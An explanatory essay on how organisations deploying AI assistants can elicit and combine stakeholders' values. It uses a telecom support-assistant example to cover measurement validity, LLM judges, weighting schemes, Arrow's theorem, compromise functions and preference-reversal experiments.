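# Value elicitation for AI deployers: deciding what a system should optimise for

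## Judging an answer and deciding what to aim for

Value elicitation means finding out from people what they want an AI system to achieve and what they would give up for it. This is the job of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system for its own purposes, because the company that built the underlying model could not know what each of its business customers would want from it. For example, a telecom company may be about to launch a customer-support assistant. The head of operations wants the assistant to close requests without involving staff, while the compliance officer wants it to make no wrong promises, above all about refunds. The finance officer wants a low cost per conversation, and customers want their problems solved.

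Suppose a customer writes that her broadband has been down for three days. The assistant apologises, explains correctly how to restart the router, states the compensation terms in the contract, and closes the request. All four parties agree that the reply is accurate and polite, and they may well give it identical marks. But the fault is in the street cabinet, so the customer still has no broadband. The head of operations counts one more request closed without staff, the compliance officer has no objection, and the finance officer is satisfied as long as nobody proposes sending a technician. All four have understood the reply but disagree about what the assistant is for, so adding a fifth rater or using a finer marking scale would not bring them closer to agreement.

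A quality judgement assesses how well an output meets criteria that somebody has already set, such as accuracy and politeness. Value elicitation has to produce those criteria, which are the stated standards for scoring a single reply or the whole system. It also has to produce the objectives, which are the results the system should bring about (a working line, for instance), and a trade-off rule for choosing between options when criteria conflict. The rule can be a strict limit, such as "Never promise a refund outside the contract, whatever that does to the closure rate", or a weighting, such as "one unsolved problem weighs as much as five handovers to staff". Two questions that are easier to forget are whose interests count and who decides when people give different answers. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, leave criteria, scales and admissible trade-offs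 to the stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in what the system does. They note that even exact scores on every criterion may not determine which option is best until somebody supplies the trade-off rule.

Judging an answer and deciding what to aim for are harder to tell apart in a meeting than on paper. *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), a study of how teams write evaluation criteria together, sorts disagreements into five kinds. People may read the wording differently, expect a criterion to work differently, hold different information, want different outcomes, or rank values differently. If the compliance officer and the head of operations argue over whether a reply is "accurate", a definition or a copy of the contract may settle it. But the compliance officer may be using the word to ask for caution, in which case the two disagree about goals.

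### From purpose to score

There are several steps between the reason for having a support assistant and a figure on a dashboard. The telecom company's purpose is to support its customers at a cost it can afford. From that purpose, somebody derives the objective that customers' faults get fixed. The criterion for meeting this objective is that the reply offers a step that would fix the fault the customer described. A measure is a procedure for checking the criterion, such as having two members of staff read a sample of transcripts and mark each one yes or no. This produces a score, such as a percentage.

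*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes the lower part of this chain with a framework from political science. The framework has four levels: a background concept with all its possible meanings, a "systematized" concept that narrows these to an explicit definition, the measurement instruments, and the measurements. The paper's worked example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator picks the groups and a definition, finds linguistic patterns that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal, has annotators count the patterns, and adds up the counts. A colleague might object that the list of patterns contains no slurs. Disabled people might object that it leaves out the habit of calling them "inspirational". Both objections concern the definition, and people can raise them without understanding the scoring software.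 However, the framework starts with a concept that somebody has already chosen to measure, and a deployer has to make that choice first.

An error in turning the purpose into an objective probably does the most harm, because it carries through to every later step and no later check will reveal it. If the head of operations commissions the assistant and writes the brief alone, "requests closed without staff" becomes the objective. The team can then measure closures perfectly without learning whether closures were the right thing to aim for.

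Criteria usually fall short of the objective by leaving something out. "Accurate and polite" covers part of what the customer wants but omits the repair. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a documentation framework of 45 questions for people who run automated evaluations, has evaluators write down what their criteria miss, whose values the criteria embed, and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all. It does not specify which set of values a company with four should adopt.

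A measure is often a proxy, something measurable that stands in for an objective that is hard to measure. The company can count closed requests from its logs, whereas it would have to call customers to learn whether their broadband works. But a request also closes when the customer gives up, so the count can rise while service gets worse.

The last step also involves decisions, though it looks like arithmetic. Wallach and colleagues note that what the measurements mean depends on the choice of population and sampling design. Transcripts from weekday mornings, for example, may reveal little about how a system performs during a Saturday-night outage. Somebody then has to combine the marks. An unweighted average of accuracy, politeness and resolution lets a gain in one offset an equal loss in another, even if nobody chose that trade-off deliberately.

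According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning practitioners often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. The tests' makers gave only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. A manager who asks staff to rate "helpfulness" from one to five makes the same jump. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) had earlier explained in *Measurement and Fairness* why the missing step matters politically. When people agree on a meaning, disputes over how to measure it are about method, but disputes over the meaning itself are debates about values, and conducting these debates in mathematics shuts out the people whom the system is most likely to affect. Both papers rely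 on worked examples rather than a trial, so they show that the confusion occurs but not how much a deployer would gain by removing it.

### Reliability, validity and the agreement of raters

Companies usually check a measure by inter-rater agreement, which is how far several people give the same items the same scores, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because two raters who each approve nine replies in ten at random will agree on 82 per cent of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a common coefficient, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two members of Chiang and colleagues' team independently sorted 40 proposed changes to criteria by the kinds of disagreement described above. Alpha was 0.48 for differences of meaning, 0.41 for differences of goals, close to zero for mental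 models and information, and −0.09 for taste. The two coders then talked until they agreed on every case. The sample is small, but it illustrates that full agreement after a discussion is partly a result of the discussion.

Inter-rater agreement is one form of reliability. A measure is reliable if it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, including at different times. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness. Validity is whether a measure captures what people meant by the concept. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree that calls for several kinds of evidence. The telecom company could gather predictive evidence by checking whether customers whose transcripts get high marks stop calling about the same fault.

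LLM judges now do much of the scoring. These are large language models that score another AI system's outputs against criteria, and their appeal is that they can score more transcripts than any team of staff could read. Somebody writes the criteria into the judge's instructions, tries several models and wordings, and runs the chosen version on all the cases. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the usual final check is to correlate the judge's scores with a reference metric, but this covers only one aspect of validity.

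High reliability cannot show that a measure is valid. Five people who count the words in each reply will agree perfectly, but they will have measured only length. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities for a judge, the share of harmless edits after which it keeps its verdict and the share of meaningful edits after which it changes its verdict. A judge that always returns the same verdict gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so a high value on the first does not guarantee any sensitivity to meaningful edits.

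They then measured both on seven LLM judges in four domains, asking them to decide whether a scientific claim overreaches its evidence. Some edits changed only register or phrasing, while others widened a claim from one river basin to all basins or removed a hedge. Human annotators determined which way each edit moved the claim. When set to comparable steadiness, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that should have changed it. Judging scientific overclaiming is very different from handling broadband faults, so the second figure shouldn't be applied to customer support, but the result shows that the gap can be large in judges that pass the ordinary stability checks.

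Agreement among several judges does not make a measurement valid if all of them answer the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case from a system of cooperating AI agents. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge's question covered any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable judges led to the same error when scored the same way. In customer support, a reply that repeats a customer's mistaken belief in order to correct it could be miscounted for the same reason. Jacobs and Wallach describe a related problem in criminal justice, where risk scores that all use arrests as a proxy for crimes will tend to correlate with one another and so give a false sense of security.

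A reliability figure may not describe the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) discusses a coefficient of 0.52 from a formula made for school tests. The set of responses largely determines this value, so an error-free scorer would have produced the same one.

Reliability still matters because, as Jacobs and Wallach note, an unreliable measure is hard to validate. But validity is also relative to a concept that somebody chose. With a perfectly valid measure of requests closed without staff, the telecom company would know how well it was meeting the head of operations' objective, but the customer with the dead line could still question that objective.

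### Who is involved, and where the deployer's choices enter

The developer is the organisation that builds a model or an AI system. The telecom company is the deployer, and the customers who type into the chat window are the users. The stakeholders include all of these, as well as people who are affected by the assistant without using it, such as the technician whose day it fills with appointments, the call-centre worker who takes over the angriest cases, and a customer's flatmate who shares the broken line.

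Publications use other names for these parties, and sometimes use the same name for different parties. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the developer Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, calls a business that builds on the model an "operator". OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour call such a business a "developer". *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls a company that modifies someone else's model a "downstream developer", and its "users" include businesses as well as consumers. The law also has its own definitions of these parties.

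A deployer that builds on someone else's model can still shape it at several points. The most visible is the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the deployer writes and the customer usually does not see. The compliance officer's ban on refund promises would go there. The deployer can also add sample exchanges, which are easy to produce but hard to interpret. On one team that Chiang and colleagues interviewed, experts corrected bad answers for the team's evaluation and gave the developers both versions. The developers then had to guess the requirement behind each correction.

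Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changes the model itself. If the telecom company fine-tunes on the past chats that staff closed fastest, the model will learn to close chats quickly, whatever the brief says about repairs. Williams and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training, so the deployer may make changes it didn't intend.

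Tool permissions involve some of the largest choices about what a system should aim for, although they look like a technical matter. An assistant without access to the technicians' calendar cannot get a street cabinet repaired, however well it writes. A cap on the credit it may grant sets a trade-off between the customer's claim and the finance officer's budget.

The company uses evaluation criteria later, when it compares versions and picks one to launch. Chiang and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked on evaluation teams and found that experts supply requirements, while developers or project leads decide which ones to include. One participant said of the people in charge that "they just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". Five of the ten came from a single project, so the pattern may be less general than the interviews suggest, but an objective could plausibly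 shrink this way to whatever is easy to score.

Developers limit what a deployer can choose. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then those of the business building on its model, then the user's. Askell and colleagues describe a similar layering, in which operators can adjust or restrict the model's default behaviour but cannot override certain protections for users. This ranking resolves conflicts between instructions but does not determine which instructions the telecom company should give. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but that describes OpenAI's own intentions, and the telecom company's finance officer has made no such commitment.

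A deployer also shouldn't count on the model to question a badly chosen objective. Anthropic's document gives the example of an airline whose system prompt says "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to". Anthropic wants Claude to follow such an instruction without being given the reason, as a new employee would, if a legitimate business reason is plausible and the potential for harm is low. The instruction "Close the request once you have given the standard advice" would probably pass the same test, even though it would leave the customer in the earlier example without broadband.

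## Why scores do not settle trade-offs

Suppose the telecom company has built two versions of its support assistant and can launch only one. Version A closes 80 per cent of requests without staff, but in 4 per cent of conversations it makes a wrong promise, such as a refund that the contract does not allow. Version B closes 65 per cent of requests and makes a wrong promise in 1 per cent of conversations. Auditors have read every conversation, so nobody doubts the figures, but the head of operations wants A and the compliance officer wants B.

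### Dominance and the additive model

The choice would be easy if one version dominated the other, meaning that it was at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. A version that closed 80 per cent of requests with 1 per cent wrong promises would dominate both A and B, and the two managers could agree on it without discussing how much either criterion matters. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each is better on one criterion. Economists call the set of undominated options the Pareto front, and both versions are on it.

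To choose between undominated options, the company needs a trade-off rule. The most familiar one is the additive value model, which puts every criterion on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each scaled score by a weight, and adds up the results:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here each v is a scaled score, each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For closure, let 60 per cent count as 0 and 80 per cent as 1, so that A scores 1 and B scores 0.25. For wrong promises, let 5 per cent count as 0 and none at all as 1, so that A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.8. If closure has the weight w, wrong promises have the weight 1 − w, and the totals are:

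V(A) = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8w

V(B) = w × 0.25 + (1 − w) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 0.55w

The two totals are equal when w is about 0.44. Above that A wins, and below it B wins. If the head of operations sets the weight on closure at 0.6, A wins by 0.68 to 0.47. If the compliance officer sets it at 0.3, B wins by 0.635 to 0.44. Both managers used the same four measurements and formula, and neither made a mistake. Another year of auditing would make the measurements more precise but wouldn't produce a value for w. If nobody states a weight but an evaluator still names a winner, the verdict depends on a trade-off rule the evaluator has supplied without declaring it (silent value completion).

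The additive form also assumes that the trade-off a person accepts between some criteria does not depend on the levels of the others, a condition set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976), a standard text on decision analysis. The telecom company's preferences could easily violate this condition. Suppose it adds a third criterion, the average cost of a wrong promise. The number of extra closures that would make up for one more wrong promise surely depends on whether that cost is €5 or €500. Scaling in a straight line also assumes that going from 60 to 65 per cent closure is worth as much as going from 75 to 80.

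### Importance depends on the range

A weight has no meaning apart from the range of its scale, so the managers cannot set w just by saying which matters more, closing requests or avoiding wrong promises. Suppose the compliance officer's weight on closure stays at 0.3, but the scale for wrong promises changes so that 10 per cent counts as 0 instead of 5 per cent. A's scaled score for wrong promises rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while B's rises only from 0.8 to 0.9. A now wins by 0.72 to 0.705, although neither the versions nor the stated weight has changed.

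But the exchange rate the weight implies has changed. On the original scale, a weight of 0.7 covers five percentage points of wrong promises, so each point is worth 0.14. A weight of 0.3 covers twenty points of closure, so each is worth 0.015. Avoiding one point of wrong promises therefore makes up for losing about 9.3 points of closure. On the wider scale, it makes up for only about 4.7. Choosing B over A gives up 15 points of closure to avoid 3 points of wrong promises, a rate of 5 to 1. Someone who would give up 9.3 points of closure for each point of wrong promises avoided will choose B, and someone who would give up only 4.7 will choose A.

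A guide to preference elicitation from Oppla calls "Which is more important, economy or environment?" a bad question, because nobody can answer it without knowing how large the impacts are. A survey that asks a company's managers to "Rate the importance of accuracy from 1 to 10" has the same problem. Somebody may well use the answers as weights in the formula, but each manager may have had a different range of accuracy in mind.

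The usual remedy is swing weighting, which von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1986) describe in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research*. The analyst asks about a specific improvement on each criterion, never about the criterion in general. In the telecom example, the analyst would start with an imaginary version at the bottom of both scales, which closes 60 per cent of requests and makes wrong promises in 5 per cent. The analyst would then ask the compliance officer which criterion to move to the top of its scale, if only one can move. Suppose the officer chooses to cut wrong promises from 5 per cent to none. The analyst gives this swing 100 points and asks how many points the other swing, from 60 to 80 per cent closure, is worth. If the officer says 43, the weight on closure is 43 divided by 143, or 0.30.

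The analyst has to ask again with the wider scale, because the swing from 10 per cent to none is twice as large. A consistent compliance officer would now give the closure swing about half as many points as before, 21.5 against 100. The weight on closure falls to about 0.18, and B wins again, by 0.78 to 0.67. The method therefore prevents an arbitrary choice of scale from deciding the launch, but it cannot make the head of operations give the same answers as the compliance officer. If both answer carefully, the company will have two well-founded weights, one on each side of 0.44.

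### Three versions and a vote

The managers may try to avoid weights by voting. Suppose the engineers add a cheap version C, and the finance officer joins the committee.

| Version | Requests closed | Wrong promises | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4% | 30 cents |
| B | 65% | 1% | 40 cents |
| C | 62% | 3% | 10 cents |

B dominates C if closure and wrong promises are the only criteria. Adding cost puts C back on the Pareto front, so even dominance depends on which criteria someone chose.

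The head of operations judges the versions by closure and ranks them A, B, C. The compliance officer judges them by wrong promises and ranks them B, C, A. The finance officer judges them by cost and ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority preferences can form a cycle like this. If the committee votes on two versions first and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

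Replacing the committee with a single manager wouldn't necessarily help. A manager who prefers whichever version is better on more criteria will run into the same cycle, because each column of the table produces one of the three rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014, revised 2025) reports that Kenneth May used this idea in 1954 to explain why individual people's preferences often form cycles in experiments.

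Majority voting is only one rule, and the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return a ranking for the group. The modern version of his theorem has five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
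- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the group's ranking also puts it strictly higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everybody's ranking of two options stays the same, the group's ranking of those two stays the same, however people rank the other options.

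Arrow's theorem states that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The telecom committee may still be able to make a reasonable decision. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all possible rankings, but the managers' actual rankings may cause no trouble. Majority voting works well if the options lie along a single line and each voter has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, the majority ranking has no cycles and the median voter's favourite comes first. The three managers would probably meet these conditions if they disagreed only about how cautious the assistant should be. But in the example they care about different things, and every version is somebody's last choice, which cannot happen with three options under these conditions.

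Relaxing the conditions can leave the group unable to decide. Allan Gibbard examined what happens if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the only rules left are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group strictly prefers one option to another when every member of an inner circle does, and any of these members can block a strict preference. A company that requires sign-off from every department has a similar rule. With the rankings above, the three departments would block one another on every pair. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) mentions another common way round the theorem, retreating to the Pareto front, which would leave the committee with A, B and C.

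The most important limit of the theorem for a small committee is that it concerns rankings only. Arrow excluded strength of preference on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Managers at the same company can at least try. Suppose each of them scores the versions from 0 to 100:

| Version | Head of operations | Compliance officer | Finance officer | Sum |
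|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 | 160 |
| B | 40 | 100 | 0 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The cycle is gone and A wins. But this scoring treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to all three. If the gap matters only half as much to the finance officer, because the company would hardly notice 30 cents per conversation, the finance column should read 30, 0 and 50. The sums become 130, 140 and 100, and B wins. No one's ranking has changed, and the finance officer still places A at the same point between B and C.

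Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that numerical utilities do not by themselves remove Arrow's impossibility result; utilities must also be comparable between people. If differences in utility are comparable, the utilitarian sum can be used, and *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) verifies that the classical characterisation of that sum still holds when a planner considers only comparable profiles. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that in the economist John Harsanyi's derivation of a weighted sum, the comparisons between people enter through the weights. So a committee that can compare strengths of preference escapes Arrow's result, but it has to decide how much each member's concerns count, which is close to the question it hoped voting would answer.

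Grades are a less demanding alternative. The managers can mark each version as good, acceptable or poor and compare the median marks. With an odd number of people, this procedure meets all five conditions, suitably reworded. It works only if "acceptable" means about the same to everybody. When people may have very different thresholds for a grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

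### Computing a compromise

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes letting software find the compromise. Each stakeholder has a separate reward function, which gives a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of situation, action and outcome. A model can learn this function from a sample of the stakeholder's ratings. Another model predicts the outcomes of each action. The software uses both to calculate each action's expected reward for each stakeholder, and a "compromise function" then picks an action.

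The compromise functions come from economics and game theory, and they reflect different ideas of fairness. Maximin, for instance, picks the action whose least satisfied stakeholder is as satisfied as possible. Suppose the telecom engineers offer a version D to which each of the three managers gives 45. Its total of 135 is the lowest of the four versions, so anyone choosing by total score will reject it. Maximin selects it, because each of the other versions gets a 0 from at least one manager. Somebody has to choose between these results, and calling both of them a compromise hides that choice.

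Vineis and colleagues leave this choice to software that tests all the strategies on past data, scores them on several metrics such as accuracy, profit and fairness between groups, and selects the one with the highest total under weights the user supplies. The software also rescales each metric so that the worst strategy in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. This brings back the problem of ranges, because adding one very poor strategy can stretch a scale and change the winner, just as moving the bottom of the scale for wrong promises from 5 to 10 per cent did.

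Rescaling matters for the stakeholders too. The framework puts all rewards between 0 and 1, which under maximin determines how much one party's full range counts against another's, though the paper presents it as a harmless way to make rewards comparable. Nash bargaining, another of the paper's functions, is less sensitive to scale. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over a disagreement point, which is what each would get if the talks failed, so doubling one party's scores throughout does not change the choice. But somebody has to set the disagreement point. For the telecom company it might be the existing call centre or no assistant at all, and these would give the finance officer very different bargaining positions.

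Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on data from Lending Club, an online lender. The stakeholders were a bank, an applicant and a regulator, and the possible actions were to grant a loan, grant a smaller one, or refuse. Strategies that only predicted repayment tended to do well on accuracy but worse on fairness, whereas the compromise strategies did better across the wider set of metrics. Making the reward functions more self-interested increased the conflict between performance and fairness. Better predictive models did not clearly change how the compromise strategies compared with the rest. However, the researchers wrote the reward functions themselves, based on typical interests, and added random noise. The test therefore shows how the calculation responds to a set of preferences, but gives little evidence of whether real banks, applicants and regulators would accept the result.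 Weights from real stakeholders would need to be tested separately.

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, let the firm state its priorities in a single formula. An AI manager chooses output, wages and social spending in a simulated market, and its target combines the welfare W of shareholders, employees, consumers and society:

U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

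The θs are the weights of the four groups, and ρ sets how easily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and as ρ falls towards 0, gains make up for losses less easily. The paper's experiments indicate that fine-tuning a model on such a formula brings its decisions closer to the firm's stated objectives. That is useful to a firm that has already chosen θ and ρ. The formula at least makes these values explicit, so people can argue about them.

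All these calculations depend on honest reports. Vineis and colleagues state this as an assumption and leave strategic behaviour to future work. In the telecom committee, the finance officer gave A a score of 60, and A won with 160 points to C's 150. If the officer had reported 40 instead, A would have had 140 points, and C, the officer's favourite, would have won. Choosing the version with the highest median score wouldn't have prevented this, because the false report lowers A's median from 60 to 40, while C's stays at 50.

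Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied strategic misreporting in systems that learn from people's comparisons of outputs. They call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. They proved that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, one person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, for example by feigning a strong preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

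Requiring strategyproofness also limits the welfare a method can guarantee. With k people, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, so with three managers it can guarantee no more than a third. The proof uses a theorem about voting by Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Average welfare is then low if the others want the opposite of what that person wants, or if nobody likes either of the two options.

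The worst case may be rare, and Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a method that does better under extra conditions. It takes the median of what people appear to want on each feature and is cautious where data are scarce. The method is approximately strategyproof, and it approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. But it assumes that the system can vary its features independently. A company choosing among three finished versions can't vary them this way, and a committee of three is too small to rely on a result that needs many people. Managers who have to defend their scores to colleagues may exaggerate less than anonymous raters would, though the theorem does not cover this.

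### Choosing the objectives before optimising them

So far the managers have disagreed about weights on a fixed list of criteria. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that it is harder to determine which objectives apply in a given situation, which are preferences and which are constraints, whose interests count, and how to resolve conflicts. Somebody has to do this before a system can optimise anything. They distinguish failures at this stage from lack of capability and from errors in estimating a proxy. A more capable assistant or a more accurate reward model will not fix these failures.

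They do not reject single scores. A single score can work when the objectives are measurable, comparable with one another, stable across situations, and legitimately open to trade. Code that must pass a set of tests comes close to this. For less obvious cases they turn the question into an empirical one with three conditions, which compare the score with a human or institutional judgement of the possible actions:

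- On the situations the system will normally meet, the score ranks the actions much as the human judgement does, with an average rank correlation of at least ρ.
- A system that always takes the highest-scoring action breaks an active constraint with a probability of at most ε.
- Under every stress test, the correlation falls by no more than a set amount, and the probability of breaking a constraint rises by no more than a set amount.

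(The ρ here is a correlation and has nothing to do with the ρ in Foster and Rawski's formula.)

The telecom company could apply these conditions to the closure rate. It would draw a few hundred past requests, write several possible replies to each, and ask a panel to rank them. It would then check how often the reply most likely to close the request was also the panel's favourite, and how often that reply broke the refund rule. It would repeat both checks with requests from the night of a large outage. The closure rate would probably fail on the broadband case with the broken street cabinet. The conditions help the company reject a bad score, but they depend on the panel's ranking. If the panel consists of the head of operations and the compliance officer, it may not produce a single ranking to compare the score with. The company also has to choose ρ, ε and the permitted losses, and by choosing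 ε it already decides how many broken constraints it will tolerate.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a small result about weighted scores. Suppose the same two actions are available in two situations, and each action's scores on every criterion are the same in both. Suppose also that a constraint applies in only one situation and reverses the right choice. A weighted sum of the scores ranks the actions the same way in both situations, so its ranking is wrong in at least one of them, whatever the weights.

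For example, two customers report a dead line in the same words. The assistant can give the standard advice and close the request, or it can hand the customer over to staff. Each action scores the same for both customers on closure, politeness and accuracy. But one customer has an emergency alarm that runs over the line, and the company must hand such cases to staff at once. Adjusting the weights cannot make the assistant close one request and hand over the other. A score may work again if the company also records whether somebody depends on the line. The proof depends mostly on its premise, but it is useful in practice. When two parties seem to disagree about weights, one of them may be thinking of a fact that the criteria leave out.

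They also include asking a question, admitting uncertainty, refusing and handing over to staff among the actions a system can choose. A company that scores only finished answers has already excluded these options. The head of operations, who wants requests closed without staff, would probably score only finished answers.

### Limits, and values that are not preferences

Under the additive model, a large enough gain in closure can make up for any given rise in wrong promises, as long as closure has some weight and its scale extends far enough. The compliance officer might object to the whole exercise on the grounds that no number of closed requests makes it acceptable to mislead a customer about money. Zhou and colleagues take this view of several kinds of harm. They hold that a helpful answer does not make a breach of privacy acceptable, and that treating an active constraint as one more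 weighted term is a category error.

This objection is right about the form of the rule. The company can set a limit first and compare only the versions that respect it. With a limit of 2 per cent wrong promises, A and C drop out and B wins, without any weight on closure. But the managers then have to agree on the limit. At 4 per cent, all three versions pass and the original dispute remains. At zero, none passes, including the compliance officer's own choice, and the company has to keep its call centre as it is. A person who says that wrong promises are never acceptable may mean that staff or software should aim to avoid them in every conversation, while accepting that any system or call centre will sometimes fail. Asking what the compliance officer would do about a version with a rate of 0.1 per cent should show whether the officer means this or a strict limit of zero.

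A deeper objection is that weights and limits both record what people prefer, and preferences are not values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) summarises the version of this objection made by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), who call the prevailing approach "preferentist". On that approach, preferences are concrete instances of values, so a system aligned with people's preferences is aligned with their values. This inference can fail when people prefer something because they are misinformed or have adapted to poor circumstances, or when their choices reflect what was available more than what they wanted. A customer who has long given up hope of seeing a technician may give full marks to a polite apology, and a head of operations may prefer a high closure rate because a bonus depends on it.

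Adding up preferences can also blur differences that stem from people's roles. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may stress holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis, although both share principles such as patient autonomy. An average of their preferences would not describe either profession. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems resemble purpose-built tools that follow norms suited to their setting and acceptable to the people concerned. The telecom company would then ask what a customer may fairly expect from a support service, as well as how many closures the managers would trade for one wrong promise.

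In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) draws on anthropology to argue that values emerge from social practice and are not properties that an analyst can extract from behaviour, quantify and hand to an optimiser. She argues that optimising a simplified measure of values can destroy the practice they emerge from. She compares this to scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany, which planted timber trees in regular rows to make them easy to count and sell. Timber output rose at first, but the forests had lost their undergrowth and much of their wildlife, and over generations they became more vulnerable to storms and disease and began to die.

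A deployer should therefore ask people for their reasons as well as their weights. A weight records how strongly somebody prefers one thing to another but not why, and the reason often determines whether the preference should count at all. If the head of operations chose a weight of 0.6 because of a bonus, the company can change the bonus. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that annotators of training data record why they preferred an answer and whether a constraint or a third party was involved.

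The arguments are weaker as a case against trade-off rules in general. The company must launch A, B, C or nothing, and each option means giving something up. If it launches B instead of A, it gives up 15 points of closure to avoid 3 points of wrong promises, whether or not anyone believes the two can be weighted. Writing down this exchange doesn't imply that they are the same kind of thing. Schmer-Galunder suggests anthropological fieldwork as one way to understand what people value, but it takes one to three years, and she herself calls it impractical. Something like that effort may be worthwhile for a system that reshapes a public service, but hardly for a choice between two support assistants.

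### Choosing without agreed weights

Decision analysts reply that people often don't need to agree on weights. If one option dominates the rest, the weights are irrelevant. If none does, the analyst can vary the weights to see whether the winner changes, which is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. In the choice between A and B, A scores higher if w is above 0.44 and B does if it is below. Managers who put w at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 should therefore all choose A.

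Dominance becomes rare as the list of criteria grows. If two options differed at random and independently on each criterion, one would dominate the other half of the time with two criteria, but only once in 16 times with five and once in 512 times with ten. Dominance may well be even rarer among real options, since engineers usually discard the versions that are bad at everything, and those left tend to be good at different things. Shortening the list makes dominance more likely, but as version C showed, leaving out a criterion can make an option look worthless when somebody has good reason to want it. Sensitivity analysis also depends on which criteria are listed, and it assumes an additive formula unless the analyst varies that too.

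In the original dispute, the head of operations sets w, the weight on closure, at 0.6 and the compliance officer sets it at 0.3. The critical value lies between the two, so varying the weights won't produce agreement. The engineers can still use the same arithmetic to decide what to work on. With w at 0.3, A would overtake B if its rate of wrong promises fell from 4 per cent to just under 2.6 per cent. At 1.4 per cent, A would win for any w above about 0.10. It would also meet a limit of 2 per cent, so the compliance officer could accept it without changing the weight or the limit.

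## Experiments with people asked to state what they want

The calculations for the telecom company treated each manager's weight as a fact that an analyst could find out by asking. This works if people already know what they want, because any sensible question should then bring out the same preference. But psychologists have found that preferences are often "constructed", meaning that people work them out only when asked, and that the form of the question affects the result.

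### Prices, choices and weights

A classic demonstration uses pairs of bets with similar average winnings, such as a 90 per cent chance of winning $4 (average $3.60) and a 30 per cent chance of winning $13 (average $3.90). In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between the bets in such pairs and later bid for each bet separately. They varied whether the bids were buying or selling prices, and whether the students played for real or received an hourly wage.

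Students who had chosen the safer bet often bid more for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this reversal by proposing that people set a bid by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward for the bet's other features. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversal among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so familiarity with gambling does not remove it.

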